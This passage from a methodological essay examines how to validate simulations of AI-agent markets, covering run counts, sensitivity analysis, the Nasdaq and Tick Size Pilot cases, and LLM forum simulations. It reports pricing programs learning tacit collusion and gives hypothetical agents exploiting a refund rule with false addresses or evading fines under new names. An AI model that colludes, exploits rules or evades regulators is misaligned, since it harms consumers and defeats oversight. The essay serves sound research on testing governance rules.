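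Huge samples make sense when the program itself is the thing under study. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of random number generators, which testers check for tiny biases using up to a hundred million numbers. LLM agents belong partly in this category. If the question is how GPT-5 Mini behaves in a particular Cournot market, each new run is a real observation of GPT-5 Mini, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that uses the model to run a factory.

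*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for simulations that need little compute. The researcher starts with at least 30 runs, divides the variance of the outcome by its average, and recalculates this ratio after each further run. The researcher stops when the ratio has changed by less than a preset threshold over a set number of consecutive runs. This rule would exclude studies with only five seeds, as well as very large studies whose size serves only to satisfy reviewers.

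However, the ratio depends on the units, so a market measured in cents would need more runs than the same market measured in dollars. It also becomes erratic when the average is near zero, as SWARM's welfare would be if each party were charged about 80 per cent of the harm. It may be simpler to stop adding runs when the interval around the difference between conditions is narrow enough for the decision.

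### What counts as one observation

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report two p-values for the same fall of 1.28 in the average collusion tier. The first, about 5 in $10^{15}$, comes from treating each of the 90 runs per condition as an independent observation. The second, 0.03125, comes from counting the six pairings instead, because runs with the same models and prompts have a lot in common.

The calculation for pairings is a sign-flip test. If enforcement did nothing, each pairing's average would be as likely to rise as to fall, which makes $2^6=64$ equally likely patterns. All six fell. Only that pattern and its mirror image are as extreme, so p is as low as six pairings allow:

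$$p=\frac{2}{64}=0.03125$$

The size of the changes is more informative. The six reductions range from 0.86 to 1.73 tiers. Treating them as a sample from a wider population of pairings gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 tiers. With 15 runs per condition, chance alone would produce about this much variation between the reductions, so there is little sign that enforcement works better on some pairings than on others.

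The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For the claim that enforcement lowered the tier for these three models in this market, the unit is the run, and chance cannot explain the result. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is the three models, and a sign-flip test on the three pairings of a model with its own copy cannot give a p below $2/8=0.25$. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rely on the pairings for their conclusions across models. Zhu and Chang similarly averaged repeated conversations with the same hotel guest and used guests as the unit.

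### Tuning a rule before testing it

Most rules have settings that somebody has to choose. Suppose a researcher tries ten penalty schemes that all work equally well, with five runs each and an SD of one tier between runs. The best-looking scheme will beat the average of the ten by about 0.7 tiers through luck alone. If the researcher reports those same runs as the test of the scheme, the effect size will include those 0.7 tiers.

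Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this by collecting new runs after their pilots. Before collecting them, they locked the chosen rules with a cryptographic digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Fresh runs remove the luck, but a mechanism selected through trials still has an advantage over one that wasn't. The enforcement scheme survived several rounds of trials in this market, whereas the paper describes no search for the most effective wording of the written prohibition. The experiment may therefore compare a refined mechanism with an unrefined one. Zhu and Chang avoided a similar mismatch in their hotel market. They had optimised a fixed menu of offers for the guests as a group, but didn't use it as a baseline because the language-model sellers had received no such help.

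A harder test of enforcement would apply the same locked rules to a model not used in the pilots, in a market with different costs.

### Six tests and one significant result

Rehm's fishery runs with and without self-government form 40 matched pairs at each level of scarcity, with the same model and seed in both runs of a pair. Under abundance, both runs had the same result in 25 pairs. Only the self-governing community succeeded in 12 pairs, and only the other one did in 3. If self-government made no difference, each of these 15 pairs would be a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

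$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{15}{0}+\binom{15}{1}+\binom{15}{2}+\binom{15}{3}}{2^{15}}=\frac{1152}{32768}\approx 0.035$$

This would count as significant if it were the only test, but Rehm ran six, one for each combination of three levels of scarcity and two outcomes (whether nobody starved in 12 rounds and whether anybody was left at the end). Six independent tests of a rule with no effect would give at least one p below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time.

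Rehm therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The smallest becomes $6\times 0.035=0.211$, which is no longer significant.

This correction may be somewhat harsh, because the two outcomes come from the same runs and the tests therefore overlap. The p of 0.035 would have needed no correction if Rehm had named that comparison in advance as his main test. A p of 0.211 also doesn't show that self-government is useless, and the best estimate is still a gain of 22.5 percentage points.

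The evidence for the gain looks weaker when the models are the unit of analysis. Only six models' success rates changed, and five of those rose. Of the 64 ways to flip the signs of these changes, 12 give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p is 0.19 before any correction for multiple tests.

Counting models also shows a difference between reasoning at length and a stocked treasury, the two remedies for fatal scarcity with equal success rates. The successes with reasoning came from five models, and those with the treasury came from only three. The treasury therefore has narrower support, even though its uncorrected p-value is smaller (0.002, compared with 0.006 for reasoning). Both p-values would survive a correction for the three variations Rehm tried.

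### What to report

Researchers should report the raw difference first, in units a reader can interpret, such as dollars per buyer or survivors per community. Cohen's d can follow if they say what varied between the runs, because "a d of 9.9 across five seeds of one configuration" is a much weaker claim than "a d of 9.9".

Researchers then need to do a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the difference changes when they vary the seed, the wording of the prompts, the model, and parameters such as the payoffs and the mix of agents. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the set-up from changes to how the prompt presents the same set-up, and recommend checking choices about single agents, their interactions and the system as a whole. They would require the least testing from a study that only explores possibilities and the most from one that recommends a policy. In one of their experiments,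 which simulated a social network, measures of polarisation depended on how strongly like-minded agents clustered and which agents occupied the network's hubs.

Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, so testing them all with and without the rule, on five seeds each, takes 2,430 runs. That is easy with scripted agents but expensive with language models. Varying one choice at a time takes fewer runs but misses cases where two settings matter only together, such as a harm charge that works only alongside audits. A reasonable compromise is to draw perhaps 50 combinations at random and run each once with the rule and once without. The 50 differences give an average, a spread and the share of combinations in which the rule helped.

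A sensitivity analysis also has to test the paper's conclusion. Aiersilan and Savitt write that the trade-offs between rules are robust to the weights in their quality score, but they checked other weights only for their effect on the agents' scores. They don't report welfare or toxicity for any rule under those weights, so a reader can't check whether the rules would rank in the same order.

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing whichever of several defensible analyses turned out best. Before collecting data, the researcher deposits a dated plan that names the main outcome, the unit of observation, the number of runs and the comparisons. This matters more for simulations than for field trials, because a researcher can rerun a simulation privately until the result looks good. A plan can still specify an unrealistic market or a poor measure, so preregistration does not replace the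 sensitivity analysis.

For someone choosing between rules, the most useful result may be whether the rules keep their ranking. Rehm's figures for fatal scarcity show how poorly an average can inform that choice. The table gives the share of runs in which nobody starved in 12 rounds.

| Model | Reasoning at length | Treasury | One-agent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 100% | 0% |
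| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| **All eight models** | **27.5%** | **27.5%** | **15.0%** |

One-agent rule ranks last overall but first for Qwen 3.5 122B. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same developer, succeeded only with the treasury. Some of these reversals may be luck, because each model had five runs per column and these four rows include the most extreme results. Five successes against none would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but the full table contains many comparisons. Until more runs per model show which reversals are real, an operator whose agents all run on one of these models has little reason to trust the bottom row.

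## What economics learned from agent-based models

A sensitivity analysis compares a simulation only with other versions of itself, but economists have also had to compare their simulations with real markets. Their agent-based models derive a market's behaviour from the rules that individual buyers, sellers or companies follow. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) surveys some 60 years of this work. In a few cases, an exchange, a regulator or ordinary companies actually did what economists had simulated, and other researchers measured the results.

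### Why a good fit proves little

Axtell and Farmer call each run of an agent-based model a sufficiency theorem. If agents start in state $S$ and follow behaviour $B$, then after $N$ interactions they will be in a new state $S'$. A run that ends in a realistic market therefore shows that its assumptions are enough to produce one. It doesn't show that real traders behave as the model assumes, because other assumptions might produce the same market.

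Suppose 100 agents make ten trades each in an online marketplace, and 300 of the 1,000 trades are fraudulent. One researcher models this with 30 agents that always cheat and 70 that never do. Another uses 100 agents that each cheat whenever it looks profitable, which is in about 30 per cent of their trades. Both models match the total. The researchers then try two rules. The first is a fine large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but the agents that always cheat ignore it. The second excludes any agent with six or more fraudulent trades. The table gives the number of fraudulent trades in the next round.

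| | 30 agents always cheat | All 100 sometimes cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 300 | 300 |
| Fine | 300 | 0 |
| Exclusion | 0 | about 285 |

Exclusion looks perfect in one model and nearly useless in the other, and the reverse is true of the fine. More data on the total would not help determine which model is right, but a count of fraudulent trades per agent would, because in one model every agent has either ten or none and in the other most have between one and five. Ecologists call this pattern-oriented modelling. They require a model to match several patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as the individual and the whole population. An extra pattern helps only if the rival explanations make different predictions about it.

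Economists usually combine such checks with calibration, or setting a model's parameters so that its output matches data. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) compares three ways of combining them. In "indirect calibration", researchers first check that the model can reproduce the broad patterns and then use data to narrow down its parameters. The other two approaches use data first to set the parameters and starting conditions, and then test the output. One of them, the "history-friendly" approach, also draws on anecdotes and historical accounts of a particular industry. Whatever the order, testing a model on the same data that set its parameters is weak evidence, because a model with enough parameters can fit almost anything. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta list excess parameters among the field's open problems. They also list counterfactuals, or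 questions about what would have happened under other circumstances, and every test of a rule involves such a question.

Calibration sometimes shows that a parameter has little to do with reality. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) describes an attempt to fit a simulated stock market to real data. Only the parameters that set order prices could be calibrated meaningfully, which suggested that some of the others did not have the meaning or effect their designer intended. A researcher who changed one of those parameters to represent a new regulation would get a precise result with little connection to any real market.

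A footnote in the survey by Windrum and colleagues, which they credit to an anonymous referee, proposes a practical standard for policy questions. Let $\Theta^*$ be the set of candidate models that match the available data, and let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the effect of the rule in model $\theta$. If the question is whether the rule helps, validation succeeds when

$$\Delta(\theta)>0\ \text{ for all }\theta\in\Theta^*\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Delta(\theta)\le 0\ \text{ for all }\theta\in\Theta^*$$

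Researchers then only have to eliminate the models that would change the answer, rather than find the one true model. In the marketplace example, the total number of frauds fails this standard, but the number per agent meets it. The standard's weakness is that $\Theta^*$ contains only explanations that somebody has thought of. SWARM is far from meeting the standard, because no data have yet eliminated any of the alternatives to its scripts.

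### Rebuilding a model to check it

A result can also come from a mistake in the code. Researchers who tried to reproduce published agent-based models almost never succeeded, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs, as Larooij and Törnberg recount in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025).

Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen had worked out a method for such comparisons in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996). Axelrod had built a model in which neighbours who already have something in common copy each other's cultural traits. The team modified a much larger simulation, Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, so that it should produce the same results, and then tested whether it did. They distinguished three degrees of agreement:

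- **Numerical identity** means that both programs produce exactly the same numbers.
- **Distributional equivalence** means that statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart.
- **Relational equivalence** means that the results respond to changes in the same way, for example by rising when a certain parameter rises.

Anyone with the original code and seeds can usually achieve numerical identity for scripted agents, but this shows only that the program runs as before. Rebuilding the model from its written description is more informative because the second team has to make every choice the description leaves open. A team that rebuilt SWARM, for example, would have to choose between its two descriptions of a deceptive agent. If the two versions ranked the rules differently, the team would learn that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. Relational equivalence may be all that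 matters for a study that compares rules. It is also a realistic aim for LLM agents because they can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Nasdaq's move to one-cent prices

In the late 1990s, the company BiosGroup simulated the Nasdaq stock market to find out what would happen if share prices could move in smaller steps. The smallest permitted step, called the tick, was then a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. After the modellers had made their predictions, Nasdaq cut the tick to one cent over six weeks from March 12, 2001. In *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, Outkin, a member of the team, later compared the predictions with what happened.

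The simulated market trades a single share. Investors receive imprecise information about its value, and dealers called market makers post prices at which they will buy and sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, is a cost to investors and income for dealers. Some agents follow hand-written strategies. Others learn, so the simulation could produce strategies that no real dealer had tried yet. Learning partly answers the Lucas critique, since the agents can change their behaviour when the rule changes.

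Nasdaq supplied records that identified the dealer behind each trade. The modellers first made sure that simulated trade sizes, volumes and prices were distributed similarly to the real ones, then used past quotes and trades to reconstruct how individual dealers behaved. They report a precision of 60 to 70 per cent for some simple strategies. Most modellers have no such data and can compare their simulations only with the market as a whole.

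Many of the team's predictions concerned "parasitic" strategies, in which a trader offers a slightly better price than another trader to trade first. Suppose an investor offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20. With a tick of 6.25 cents, a parasite must pay $62.50 more than the investor. With a one-cent tick, the parasite must pay only $10 more. In the simulation, prices followed the share's true value less closely as the tick shrank, provided there were many parasites.

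The team made six main predictions, and Outkin found support for all but one.

| Prediction for a smaller tick | Outkin's assessment |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect true value less well | Strong but indirect evidence |
| Volume will rise by 15% to 600% | Missing from his list of confirmed predictions |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Not all types of investor benefited |
| Dealers will change strategy abruptly | Unambiguous support |
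| Certain spreads may become more common than others | Quotes clustered significantly |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More traders stepped ahead of customers' orders |

Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of the six predictions as correct, but some were hard to get wrong. One was that the effect on wealth would be "ambiguous", which fits almost any outcome. The modellers had already seen dealers change strategy abruptly when Nasdaq cut the tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997. The volume prediction, the only one with numbers, allowed the new volume to be anywhere from 1.15 to 7 times the old. The modellers also judged the predictions themselves, relying partly on a report by Nasdaq's economists.

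Independent research is less favourable to the first prediction. Hendrik Bessembinder's *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization* (2003) found that quoted spreads fell substantially on both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, especially for heavily traded shares, with no sign of damage to the supply of liquidity. *Liquidity and Market Efficiency* (2008), by Tarun Chordia, Richard Roll and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, found that short-term returns on New York shares became less predictable as the tick shrank, which suggests that prices incorporated information better. This second study covers a different exchange, so it doesn't refute a prediction about Nasdaq, but it makes "strong" support hard to accept. The six predictions also omit the average size of the spread, which small investors would probably have most wanted to know.

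The prediction about parasites has held up best. It specifies a mechanism, and Outkin thinks smaller ticks also contributed to the later growth of high-frequency trading. But the economist Lawrence Harris had already argued in the 1990s, without simulating a market, that small ticks would make it cheap to step in front of other people's orders. A simulation should get credit for a successful forecast only to the extent that the forecast improves on what an informed person would have predicted without it.

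The Nasdaq model also shows that one pattern can have several causes. In the 1990s, critics accused Nasdaq dealers of colluding because certain spreads were suspiciously common, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated. Spreads clustered in the same way in the simulation, where no dealers colluded. Because collusion could produce the pattern too, a regulator deciding whether to punish dealers for collusion would have needed evidence beyond the clustering.

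### The Tick Size Pilot

Fifteen years later, the SEC ran nearly the opposite experiment. Congress worried that one-cent ticks gave dealers too little reason to trade small companies' shares. In October 2016, the SEC's pilot programme began raising the tick to five cents for about 1,200 randomly chosen small-company stocks, while roughly 1,400 others kept the one-cent tick as a control group. This controlled trial provided much better evidence than Nasdaq's 2001 change, which had applied to every stock and happened during a market crash.

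In 2017, Charles Collver published an agent-based study of the pilot that examined how a wider tick would affect market makers' profits. His code is public under the title *A Zero-Intelligence Agent-Based Model of a Modern Limit Order Market*. By default, it simulates a single market for 100,000 steps, with one market maker, 38 other traders who post prices and 50 who accept them. The traders place orders largely at random, much like Gode and Sunder's. The user can set the tick to one or five cents and can add a "penny jumper", which resembles the parasites in the Nasdaq model. The simulation can therefore separate two ways in which a wider tick might raise a market maker's profit: a larger margin on each trade and less undercutting by rivals. The study appeared when the pilot was already running, so agreement between their results would be weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

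Market makers' profits did rise in the real trial, by about 40 per cent in the stocks with wider ticks. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* treats this as a notable increase but points out that the tick was five times as large. If market makers receive only a fraction of what other traders lose, a wider tick is an inefficient way to subsidise them.

Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, measured many other effects. They separated stocks with an average spread of five cents or less before the pilot from those with an average of ten cents or more. The effective spread in the table estimates what traders actually pay, and depth is the number of shares on offer at the best prices. All changes are relative to the control group.

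| | All test stocks | Narrow spread before | Wide spread before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | +17% | +112% | −12% |
| Effective spread | +46% | +128% | almost no change |
| Depth | +275% | +326% | +82% |

The average effect describes neither kind of stock well, and the effect on the quoted spread has opposite signs for the two kinds. A simulation of a single stock has to start with either a narrow or a wide spread, and this choice can determine whether the rule seems to widen spreads. Economists had expected the difference. Rindi and Werner cite an earlier mathematical model of traders' choices, co-developed by Werner, that distinguished the two cases.

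The trial also affected stocks in the control group, where quoted spreads rose by 21 per cent and effective spreads by 13 per cent. Rindi and Werner suspect that market makers left these stocks for the more profitable ones with wide ticks. Collver's simulation couldn't have shown such a move, since its only market maker has no other stock to trade. The evidence for this move is not conclusive. NYSE's *Tick Constrained Stocks* reports that effective spreads fell by 5 per cent in the control group and rose by 54 to 59 per cent in the three test groups. Rindi and Werner's comparison of the months before and after the change also spans a presidential election, though they adjust for the volatility that investors expected.

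If market makers did move between the two groups of stocks, even a randomised trial gives a biased estimate of a universal rule's effect. Rindi and Werner expect that spreads would widen more, and depth would increase less, if every stock had a five-cent tick, because market makers could no longer switch groups. A trial that taxed half of the markets on a platform for AI agents could be biased in the same way.

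The pilot, which widened ticks, also indirectly tests the Nasdaq predictions about narrowing them. Rindi and Werner found no significant change in volume relative to the control group, which fits poorly with a model in which a smaller tick raises volume by at least 15 per cent. They also found that trades moved prices about 50 per cent more when ticks were wider. They interpret this as better price discovery (prices absorbing information faster), which would agree with the Nasdaq team's first prediction. Neither comparison is decisive, because small companies in 2016 differ from the whole of Nasdaq in 2001.

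### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Economists simulated a change of rule in both stock-market cases, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated a behaviour. In its simulations, two simple learning programs set prices for competing companies and learned to keep them high without communicating or being told to collude.

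The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for charging price $a$ after seeing the previous round's prices $s$. When it earns a profit $\pi$ and sees the new prices $s'$, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. With 15 possible prices there are $15\times15=225$ pairs of previous prices, so each table has 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random, which it does less often over time.

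Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, which made the original cut unprofitable, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. Economists call this pattern punishment, and in theory it is what sustains collusion.

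Critics argued that programs may keep prices high by mistake rather than through collusion, because they stop exploring before they have properly learned how much they could gain from a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied learning programs that operated batteries, buying and selling electricity, and attributed the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that prices came much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their value estimates for prices they had not charged. The forced price cuts are evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, since a program that was merely stuck would not respond to its rival. But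 a program could also have learned that response from too little experience.

The dispute matters for regulation. If high prices depend on punishment, a regulator might ban programs from reacting to their rivals' prices. If high prices come from poor learning, better software could lower them without any rule, and companies might want that software because each could earn more by undercutting its rival. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could also improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning. Intervening would be much less useful against programs that had already learned to punish.

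Field evidence came from German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted pricing software starting in 2017. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations that had a local competitor. In areas with only two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

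This is a much closer match than anything in the Nasdaq case. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, and a single adopter should have gained something. The delay is consistent with programs that need time to learn. However, Assad and colleagues had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations choose whether to adopt, they also relied on decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

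They also did not observe what the software did. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behavior. Two stations that changed their prices every hour would take 57 years to get through 500,000 rounds, so programs learning from scratch at real stations could not have settled within a year. The real software may have trained on simulated or past data, or used a faster method. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay offered another possibility in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), where prices rise because programs react to rivals quickly and predictably, without learning to collude. The German results therefore support the warning that pricing software can weaken competition, but they provide much less evidence about which mechanism is responsible, and so about which rule would help.

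### Simulated societies and a real forum

Language models have revived interest in simulating people, because agents built on them can talk, remember and explain themselves. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations and found that language models had not solved the old problem of validation. In 22 of the studies, every main check was subjective, such as whether human judges or another language model found the agents believable, and 15 of those had no objective checks at all. Most of the 35 studies reported a single run, and none varied its assumptions widely enough to show which ones mattered.

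Larooij and Törnberg's search dates from March 2025, and some governance experiments from 2026, such as Rehm's and Vaid's, use more repeated runs. But more runs do not address their main complaint, that researchers often validate the wrong thing. Many simulate social media to find out how a ranking algorithm affects users, then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The ranking algorithm may not depend on writing style. To study its effects, a simulation needs to reproduce when and how users react to each other.

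Comparing a simulation with real behaviour can reveal errors even when the simulation looks believable. In one study, simulated Reddit users copied early likes and dislikes more strongly than real people do. A rule that hid early votes would probably look more effective in that simulation than it would be on Reddit.

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) tried to do better. They simulated the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like forum whose complete history is available to researchers. Their agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety restrictions, because ordinary models tend to be too polite for an internet forum. They used ten 30-day periods of real data to set the rates at which simulated users joined, left and posted. They then ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each,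 and compared the results with 30 other periods of real data.

| Measure | Simulation compared with Voat |
|---|---|
| Users, new posts, daily active users | Similar (99% intervals overlap) |
| Topics | Nearly the same |
| Comments and thread length | Higher |
| Repeated contact between the same users | Less frequent |
| Abusive language in opening posts | Much higher |
| Abusive language in comments | Lower |

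The separate comparison periods and the 30 runs make this far more convincing than a believability test. But the simulation did best on quantities that its designers had largely built in. They had calibrated the population's size and activity, and the agents discussed links from the real forum. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient test when the target varies widely, and the number of users ranged from 385 to 721 across the ten calibration periods.

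The failures are more useful to researchers who want to test a rule. A filter on opening posts would remove more abuse in the simulation than on Voat, and a filter on comments would remove less, so a researcher might recommend the wrong one. The agents also had no memory of their own, which Tomašević and colleagues link to some of the differences from Voat. A reputation system depends on users meeting again and remembering each other, so this simulation would be poorly suited to testing one. It might still be good enough to estimate how many posts a moderator would have to read each day.

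A stronger test would use a real forum that changed its rules. Researchers could calibrate the simulation to the months before the change, introduce the new rule and compare the predicted effect with the real one. Matching a forum under only one set of rules does not check $\Delta$, the most important number.

### What copying an agent makes possible

Some of these difficulties are specific to people. Researchers can't rerun March 2001 with Nasdaq's dealers trading under the old tick size. But because an AI agent is software, a researcher who has its model, prompt and tools can run it again under both the old and new rules.

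The Nasdaq modellers had to infer each dealer's strategy from its trades, but researchers can compare a copy of an AI agent with the original more directly. If a company keeps records of what its purchasing agent saw before each decision, a researcher can show the copy the same information and compare the choices. If the deployed agent accepted the first offer in 80 per cent of recorded cases and the copy does so in 79 per cent, the sandbox contains roughly the right agent. A rate of 40 per cent would mean that something is different, perhaps a hidden instruction or an update to the model. The recorded cases all come from the old rules, so the check would also have to include whatever can be tried safely under the new rules.

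Having the code isn't enough to explain why a simulation behaves as it does. Everyone in the debate over pricing programs could read the Q-learning equation, and they still disagreed about why prices were high. They made progress by altering the programs, such as changing how they learned or forcing a price cut. Researchers can do the same with language models. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot market, they could remove the rival's past output from the prompt to test whether the companies divide the market in response to each other or would specialise anyway. Penalties aimed at coordination make more sense if the companies are responding to each other.

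Economists still have a large advantage over people who study AI agents because they have decades of data. They know many regular features of share prices and can reject a model that lacks them. Even these features need rechecking. In his doctoral dissertation, Ratliff-Crain tested whether 11 patterns from a 2001 study held for the 30 Dow Jones stocks in 2018 and 2019, and found support for only eight. Markets of AI agents have hardly any established patterns yet, and a new generation of AI models could change them within months. With so few patterns to match, $\Theta^*$ stays large and often contains models that predict different effects of the rule.

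A copy of an agent also leaves out its owner. The simulation of the Tick Size Pilot could not represent the possibility that market makers would decide to leave for more profitable stocks. Similarly, if a tax makes an AI agent unprofitable, its owner might rewrite the prompt, switch to a cheaper model or take the business to another platform. Running a thousand copies of the original agent won't show which the owner would choose, so researchers have to model the owners as well, and they still face the old problems of simulating people.

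## From the sandbox to deployment

How closely a sandbox has to resemble a deployment depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The collapse of a crude simulated market can be a useful warning, but a forecast that a tax will cut fraud by 12 per cent is reliable only if nearly everything in the simulation is right.

### Four conclusions and what each one needs

The table lists four conclusions people might draw, starting with the least demanding. Each also needs an outcome measure that captures something people care about.

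| Conclusion | Must the comparison isolate the rule and exceed the noise? | How realistic must the agents be? | What must the deployment share with the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | No | Some real agent could act this way | The opportunity to fail |
| A rule can be exploited | No | Somebody could find the exploit and would want to use it | The same gap in the rule |
| One rule beats another | Yes | Realistic enough to rank the rules correctly | Whatever affects the two rules differently |
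| A rule has an effect of a given size | Yes | They respond as often and as strongly as real agents | Whatever noticeably changes the size |

Suppose two simulated agents allocate a hospital's beds. Each puts a provisional hold on a bed and waits for the other to confirm, and in one run out of 200 a ward stays empty overnight. The hospital can learn from this failure without a control condition, because it only has to check whether its own booking system allows holds with no time limit. The 199 good runs are much weaker evidence that the failure is rare, because the real agents might get stuck every week.

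One example is also enough to show that a rule can be exploited. Suppose a marketplace refunds buyers whose parcels arrive late, and a buying agent discovers that it can give a false address, collect the refund and then correct the address to receive the goods. If the real refund rule has the same gap, the exploit matters even if 99 out of 100 agents never found it. The researcher must still check that the agent exploited the rule and not a bug in the simulator. A search that finds no exploit proves less, because the attacker may have been too weak.

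Ranking two rules is harder. Let an agent gain $g$ by cheating, let $q$ be the chance of getting caught and $F$ the fine. In a sandbox with ten permanent agents, the fine deters cheating if $qF$ is at least $g$. If agents can leave and come back under a new name for a price $k$, a caught agent pays whichever is cheaper, so the condition becomes

$$q\,\min(F,k)\ \ge\ g$$

If cheating gains an agent $20 and carries a 25 per cent chance of a $100 fine, the expected fine is $25, so cheating loses money on average. If a caught agent can escape the fine by buying a new name for $5, the expected cost falls to $1.25 and cheating becomes profitable. An alternative is a $100 deposit that every agent must make before trading and loses if caught. In the sandbox, the fine and the deposit deter cheating equally well, but the deposit ties up honest agents' money, so the fine looks better. In the real market,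 only the deposit works, because an agent must make a new one each time it takes a new name.

Errors that affect both rules equally can leave their ranking unchanged, but they will make a forecast of an effect's size wrong. Suppose the fine cuts fraud among the ten permanent agents from 20 to 10 per cent of trades. If half of the fraud in the real market comes from agents that change names, and the fine doesn't deter them, fraud falls only to 15 per cent. The rule still reduces fraud, but if each percentage point of reduction is worth $1 million a year to the platform and enforcement costs $7 million, an expected profit of $3 million becomes a loss of $2 million.

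### Differences that can reverse a result

In their 2026 guide, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They warn that governance that suffices in the first setting does not carry over to the other two. Whoever runs a sandbox controls every agent in it, so a sandbox always has an authority able to collect a fine, even when it represents an open market that has none.

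Open markets also let new agents in, whereas most simulations keep the same population throughout. Suppose a platform bans sellers that cheat in one trade out of ten, and new throwaway accounts that cheat in three out of ten take over their customers. The ban would remove the fraud in the sandbox, but in the real market those customers would be cheated three times as often.

An agent that can easily register new names can undermine voting as well as fines. Each of the five agents in Rehm's fishery has one vote. If one of them could register four extra names, it would have five of the nine votes and could pass any law by itself.

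Human users can make a rule less effective if it depends on them. In a simulation, a script that stands in for a manager might check every large order carefully, so requiring approval for orders above a limit would catch many mistakes. A real manager who receives 200 requests a day may approve them all. If the agents' designers have removed their own checks because they rely on the manager, the approval limit makes mistakes more likely.

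When agents use real tools and money, some failures are nobody's fault. In a sandbox where parcels arrive late only because sellers are careless, a fine for lateness punishes only careless sellers. During a real carriers' strike, the fine would also punish careful sellers, and those with thin profit margins might leave the market first.

Some problems take a long time to develop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers vending machines that AI agents run in real offices. It describes agents whose language became increasingly grandiose as they talked to themselves and one another. In extreme cases, they treated their work as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. A rule requiring two agents to agree on every purchase might therefore improve decisions in a short test but obstruct them after several months.

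Rules can also interfere with one another. Suppose a marketplace fines sellers for late deliveries and for cancelled orders. Either fine alone might make sellers more careful about what they promise. With both, a seller that has run out of stock can avoid an immediate fine by shipping an empty box.

Finally, operators may redesign their agents in response to a rule. If a regulator fines agents whose logs contain a competitor's prices, an operator can stop its agent from logging them. The agent may still match those prices, but the regulator no longer has the evidence.

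Few of these differences matter for every rule. To find which ones matter for a particular rule, a researcher can check what each step in its intended operation relies on. A fine relies on finding the offender again, so how easily an agent can take a new name is critical. A limit on the size of any single payment can be enforced without identifying the payer, although an agent might evade it by splitting the payment.

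### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of both simulated and real businesses, which allows a rough comparison. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a language model runs a vending machine. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the second version lasts a simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents each run a machine and can undercut one another or make deals.

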